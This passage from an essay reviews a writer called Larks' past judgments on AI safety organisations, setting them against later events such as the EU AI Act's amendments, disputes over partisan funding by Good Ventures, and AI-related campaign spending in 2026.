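Political attention moved to general-purpose AI instead. National governments added duties for it to their version of the law in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release but after months of work. The European Parliament added its own in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the underlying models with self-regulation, and mostly failed. The Act came into force in August 2024.

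The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply and lists loss of human control over AI among the risks companies should assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

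The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, December 2026) covers the amendment's new ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

| Part of the Act | Starting date |
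|---|---|
| Ban on subliminal manipulation, which Larks had welcomed | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Power to fine the makers of those models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) |
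| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) |

Larks read the draft accurately but was too pessimistic about what would happen to it. The part most relevant to existential risk is in force, while the near-term duties that the original proposal was meant to create have not yet taken effect. Larks' general point about amendments partly holds, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose AI before they adopted the law. When they amended it within two years, they mainly postponed parts of it.

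The Act is the best evidence for the concession Larks made in 2021, since a bill about near-term harms came to include duties about loss of control. But it does not show that the near-term bill was necessary. The European Commission set up a new AI Office to supervise general-purpose models rather than simply reusing a regulator built for biometrics, and California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk without a near-term law to attach them to. The Act also still excludes military AI and largely excludes models that a company keeps for its own internal research, both gaps that Larks noticed. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so it is too early to say whether the duties make companies more careful.

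### Does one concern crowd out the other?

Larks suggested that a company or institution could respond to worries about extinction by warmly agreeing that AI ethics is important and then working on privacy. Public critics have usually been blunter. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how public debate handles extreme risks, discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial used present harms to dismiss existential risk openly, rather than to avoid the subject politely as Larks described.

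Most of the argument since 2023 has been about the reverse claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes one version of this claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and questions whether more investment must distract anyone. It also observes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms to their brands. This counts against the distraction claim, but it is roughly what Larks would have predicted if companies find ethics the more comfortable subject.

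Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which participants still worried about much more. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

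The experiments are fairly strong evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds, at least right after they read a headline. They provide little evidence about organizations, which have limited budgets and agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, makes this point and lists funding and regulatory attention among the open questions. Larks' claim was about that sort of deflection, which the experiments barely test.

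A direct test of Larks' worry about recruitment would introduce one group to existential risk through bias or job losses and another through the technical arguments, then compare how many in each group took it seriously. Ideally, the participants would be machine-learning researchers, the people Larks wanted to persuade. No one seems to have run this experiment. The closest evidence is message testing by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization. They found that messages about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern about AI. This favors the people Larks disagreed with only slightly, because someone who becomes worried about chatbots and mental health is not necessarily any closer to worrying about extinction.

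The best institutional example is the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2023, largely out of concern about the most advanced models. Its early work also covered AI's effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

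People who work on AI ethics could reasonably see this as the crowding out they had feared, although the government's reasons seem to have been more about national security and economic growth than extinction. The change mildly supports Larks' argument, because the institute did not need to focus on algorithmic bias to get started, and dropping the issue did not end its work on extreme risks. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. But the institute still works on some near-term issues, such as fraud and child abuse, and hardly any politician would call concern about those mistaken.

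## Partisan ties, loss of focus and donation decisions

Larks' remarks about particular organizations are usually a sentence or two in an entry mostly about papers and budgets, and very few mention a political party. The clearest such remark is about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that advises the US government on new technologies. In 2021 Larks wrote that CSET seemed to have good connections to the government, "especially the Democratic Party, who are currently in power". Its co-founder, Jason Matheny, had left for several senior posts in the Biden administration. Larks added that most of the people CSET hired seemed to be "politics people, not EA people", and that it was mainly working on near-term issues.

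In the same entry Larks reviewed a CSET paper by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, who had used the language model GPT-3 to write propaganda tweets and to give articles a partisan slant. Larks thought they had obviously written the paper for "a left-wing audience", but that this made sense because CSET was trying to influence the administration at the time. Larks did not suggest that writing for this audience had changed the findings.

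A party has captured an organization when the organization bends its conclusions to suit the party or keeps quiet about the party's mistakes. Larks gave no example of CSET doing either. A think tank whose staff move into government will look close to whichever party is hiring, which in 2021 was the Democrats. But CSET's connections with Democrats must have become much less useful once Donald Trump returned to office in 2025.

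If anything, CSET's focus seems to have moved towards existential risk. Helen Toner, one of its senior researchers, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the leading AI companies were seriously trying to build AGI, and that many people working on it thought it could lead to human extinction. She became CSET's interim executive director the next year.

### GCRI and January 6

Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published a statement after the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Larks wrote that the statement "condemns the protest" and called its link to global genocide "a bit of a stretch". In GCRI's *January Newsletter* (2021), the staff described two main links to global catastrophe: visions of genocide against non-white people, and disinformation that also makes it harder to deal with climate change and the pandemic.

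The disinformation link is reasonable. Larks was right that the genocide link is weaker, because people who fantasize about killing much of humanity are usually far from able to do it. But "protest" was too mild a word for a crowd that broke into the building and interrupted the certification of an election.

GCRI describes itself as nonpartisan and welcomes constructive contributions from people of all political views. A Republican might doubt this after reading the statement, which names right-wing extremism as the main source of terrorism in the United States since the September 11 attacks. But opposing political violence doesn't mean supporting a party, and GCRI published a similar statement condemning the Russian government for invading Ukraine.

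GCRI's research is better evidence of whether it was losing focus than its statements are. In 2021 Baum and Andrea Owe wrote about sustainability, about animals and nature in AI ethics, and about whether artificial life counts towards biodiversity. Larks summarized these papers without complaint. In an earlier review, Larks had called GCRI's productivity especially noteworthy given its small budget.

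### Distraction at universities

Larks worried more about loss of focus at universities than about partisan ties. Larks's 2020 entry on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge described its work as mainly near-term. One of its papers objected that people too often depict AIs as white. Larks replied that objecting to black robots would be about as plausible, since "robot" comes from a Slavic word for forced labor. Larks dropped the centre's entry in 2021.

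Larks changed position twice on Leverhulme's neighbor, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In the 2020 conclusion, Larks admitted having been "quite harsh" on CSER in the past because much of its work seemed irrelevant, but said its productivity and focus had significantly improved. A year later, Larks agreed with Nuño Sempere that many CSER researchers were not really focused on the long-term future. Both judgments were impressions that Larks didn't support by counting papers.

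In the same 2021 entry, Larks calls one CSER paper excellent. In that paper, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield warned that OpenAI could break European competition law by keeping its promise to help, instead of compete with, a rival that got close to AGI. A center can therefore do a lot of irrelevant work and still produce a worthwhile paper, which is awkward for donors because they usually fund the whole center.

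Larks had a milder version of this worry about the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. In 2020, Larks wrote that the risk with academic institutions "is they get 'distracted'". Rohin Shah, a researcher and newsletter editor whom Larks rated very highly, was also leaving CHAI for DeepMind.

Later events support the worry only a little. In 2023 Cambridge put CSER and Leverhulme together in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which covers much more than extinction. Russell now leads an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name joins the two concerns that Larks wanted to keep apart. But university administration has done more damage than loss of focus. Oxford closed Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 after years of restricting its hiring and fundraising. The institute had kept working on existential risk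 throughout. Larks noticed the fundraising ban in 2021 but could not find out the reason for it.

### "Grifters and ideologues"

Larks also doubted the bodies meant to oversee AI companies. In a 2021 paper, Peter Cihon and colleagues surveyed how managers, workers, investors and others can change AI companies' behavior. Larks asked what would stop oversight bodies from "filling up with grifters and ideologues", and wasn't sure that the paper's success stories had done any good.

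Google had already run into a version of this problem. In 2019 it announced an outside council on AI ethics, and many employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The ideological dispute led Google to cancel the council less than two weeks after announcing it, before the council had done anything.

OpenAI's board is a more important case. In November 2023 the directors, including Toner, fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Some of his supporters blamed effective altruist ideology, a complaint roughly like Larks' but directed at Larks' own side. But the board failed mainly because employees and investors had more power than it did, and better directors would have had the same problem.

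### Where Larks' money went

None of the remarks about parties seems to have affected Larks' donations. Decoded, the conclusions of the last two reviews come to this:

| Organization | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donation | Donation |
| CHAI | "Significant donation" | None; over six years of reserves |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Probable donation | None; probably second choice |
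| CSER | None directly | None |
| CSET | None; already well funded | None; already well funded |
| GCRI | None; no reason given | None; no reason given |

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individual researchers and small projects that ordinary donors would struggle to find. BERI hires engineers and assistants for university research groups that can't easily hire their own.

Larks mostly passed over organizations because they had plenty of money or disclosed too little. In 2020 Larks thought DeepMind, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute would gain little from extra donations, and could not endorse MIRI because it had published so little research for years. The reasons were much the same in 2021. CSET had started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy and raised about $50 million more in 2021, so Larks never had to decide whether CSET's Democratic connections were a reason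 not to give.

GCRI is the one organization where a political remark might have affected Larks's donation decision, because it was small and wanted donations. A more mundane explanation is that it already had enough money. At the end of 2021 its reserves covered about 20 months of spending, more than the roughly 18 months Larks considered reasonable.

Concern about focus did influence one choice. Larks liked BERI partly because it could strengthen academic research while keeping it on the mission, which direct grants to universities might not do. Larks also noted that a gift to BERI would indirectly support CSER. This was a clever way to help a center with a mixed record, but the case for it is somewhat weaker given the 2021 review, where Larks described BERI as very unlikely to refuse a request unless it was "literally illegal or similar". BERI chose which groups to help, then mostly let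 them decide what they needed, so it could do little to keep a distracted group on topic.

Personal acquaintance is a likelier source of bias in Larks's donation decisions than party politics. In 2021 Larks donated to the Long-Term Future Fund and knew two of its four managers reasonably well. Larks criticized the fund because the total on its website was about eight months and $3.5 million out of date, and because it had begun to let people apply anonymously, but donated anyway because the managers had privately shared enough information. Larks did have good reasons to like the fund, and it was the clear favorite when Larks asked organizations whom else they would fund.

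### The Bay Area preference

Larks turned a political judgment into a funding preference most clearly in the notes on the San Francisco Bay Area. Larks had "a mild preference" for projects elsewhere because the region was expensive and dysfunctional and because some funders favored it. In 2020, Larks complained of power cuts and "aggressive homelessness", but replaced these in the 2021 version with "numerous cult-like-things".

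A LessWrong commenter objected that there was by then enough evidence to check, by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind, or CHAI with Oxford. The commenter said enough people had worked in both places to make the comparison meaningful, and added that the Bay Area had by far the best record in the world for producing technology companies.

Larks doubted that such a small and messy sample could settle much. More importantly, someone who has already read an organization's papers learns little from where it is located. Larks called location a "somewhat secondary factor" that might be a proxy for things that are hard to observe. Larks also thought, without having checked, that past donations had gone more to Bay Area organizations than to others. The 2020 decision fits this, since CHAI is in Berkeley. A preference this weak is harmless, but it's not clear why it was worth including.

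### The parties change their positions

Larks' only general remark about American parties concerned the pandemic. In 2020 Larks recommended a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer, about how easily the disaster had become political. Larks was struck that the two parties' positions had managed to "flip three times without ever producing an effective response". Larks also found it plausible that governments had, on the whole, made the pandemic worse. That is hard to reconcile with the vaccines governments had helped to pay for, which were reaching their first patients the month Larks wrote.

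Republican leaders have changed their positions on AI almost as quickly. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December, then signed the White House accord with AI companies in September 2026.

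The Senate vote makes the parties look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear that the ban would fail. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the removal effort with Democrat Maria Cantwell, was mainly concerned about children and musicians. The vote shows that many Republicans would not protect AI companies from state regulation, but it is very little evidence of what they thought about extinction risk.

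The public is not very divided by party over AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey the same year, large majorities of both parties preferred to keep safety rules even if that slowed AI development.

Legislators are more divided. Support for AI regulation in Congress leans Democratic, but it isn't yet a test of party loyalty. Democratic governors signed all three of the state laws on frontier AI. Democrats Lori Trahan and Adam Schiff are behind two of the three main proposals in Congress, and Transformer reported that the third, the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025 to require testing of advanced AI, and Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, opposed California's SB 1047.

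### Attacks from the right

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had opposed the ban on state laws and supported California's SB 53. It had also hired former Biden officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who had once worked at CSET. Its opponents could therefore cite the kind of connection Larks noticed in 2021.

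An attack from one party is still poor evidence that the other party controls the target. Sacks was a technology investor who disagreed with Anthropic about regulation, and he would probably have objected to the same policies from a company staffed mostly by Republicans.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, makes the broader accusation that AI safety is a network of donors who channel money to left-of-center causes. By its count, the donors have given $611 million to political campaigns, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money supports much of the field, gave $135 million of that and nothing to Republicans.

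The total is misleading. It includes money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who said after its collapse that he had secretly given Republicans about as much as Democrats. The "machine" also includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes Coefficient Giving supports. The argument about Moskovitz is harder to dismiss, because a field that depends so heavily on one Democratic donor could shift toward his politics without anyone intending it.

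### Does the main funder avoid the right?

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz did not want the association. Habryka said he had pieced this together from things he had heard. If he was right, policy groups would have a strong incentive to avoid Republicans, and funding would make the field partisan.

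Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, responded in *lukeprog's quick takes* shortly before Republicans took control of the White House and Congress. He confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. But he said the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had suggested, and that his team regularly recommended such work to other donors. Good Ventures also funded groups that dealt with Republicans, such as Horizon, which places fellows in congressional offices of both parties.

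Muehlhauser argued that right-of-center work on catastrophic AI risk was short of good projects rather than money. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available, but that after years of searching his team had found only a few projects worth recommending. Habryka replied that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, at least for his own team. Habryka also thought that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do this work.

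A shortage of projects does not really refute the criticism, because founders who expect the largest funder to turn them down are less likely to start an organization, which leaves the funder with few to support. Another participant sensibly argued that donors are entitled to refuse work that conflicts with their values, but that a funder this dominant should say so clearly so that others can fill the gap. Muehlhauser's reply made the policy clearer, but only after others had pressed him, and he does not seem to have answered when someone asked which kinds of advocacy he meant.

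This is better evidence of a partisan tilt than anything Larks wrote about CSET or GCRI. It does not show capture, though, because neither side of the argument described a grantee that changed its conclusions to please Democrats.

### Campaign money in 2026

By 2026, supporters of AI regulation were openly spending money to win over Republicans. Public First Action, a group set up with help from two former members of Congress, one from each party, had received $20 million from Anthropic. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that the group would spend $15 million to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. This is ordinary advocacy, and the group's opponents do the same. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president,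 has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Some of the new giving looks more like diplomacy. Shultz (2026) found in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown had given $250,000 to a Republican committee for Senate races and $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Brown had donated little before, and not to Republican candidates. Shultz noted that the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the Trump administration.

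*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) covered the rush of spending in October. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused committees had spent $72.3 million by November 6. Committees that wanted light regulation had spent $27.9 million, and those on the other side, which Gage divides into AI safety and "AI populists", had spent $44.4 million. Two populist committees together targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost.

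That record is less impressive than it sounds, because committees can pick opponents who are already in trouble. AI companies were also unpopular for reasons mostly unrelated to the advertising. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers across ten states. An exit poll that Gage cites found that AI and data centers were a major factor for 56% of voters. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't separate voters worried about dangerous AI from those who didn't want a data center nearby.
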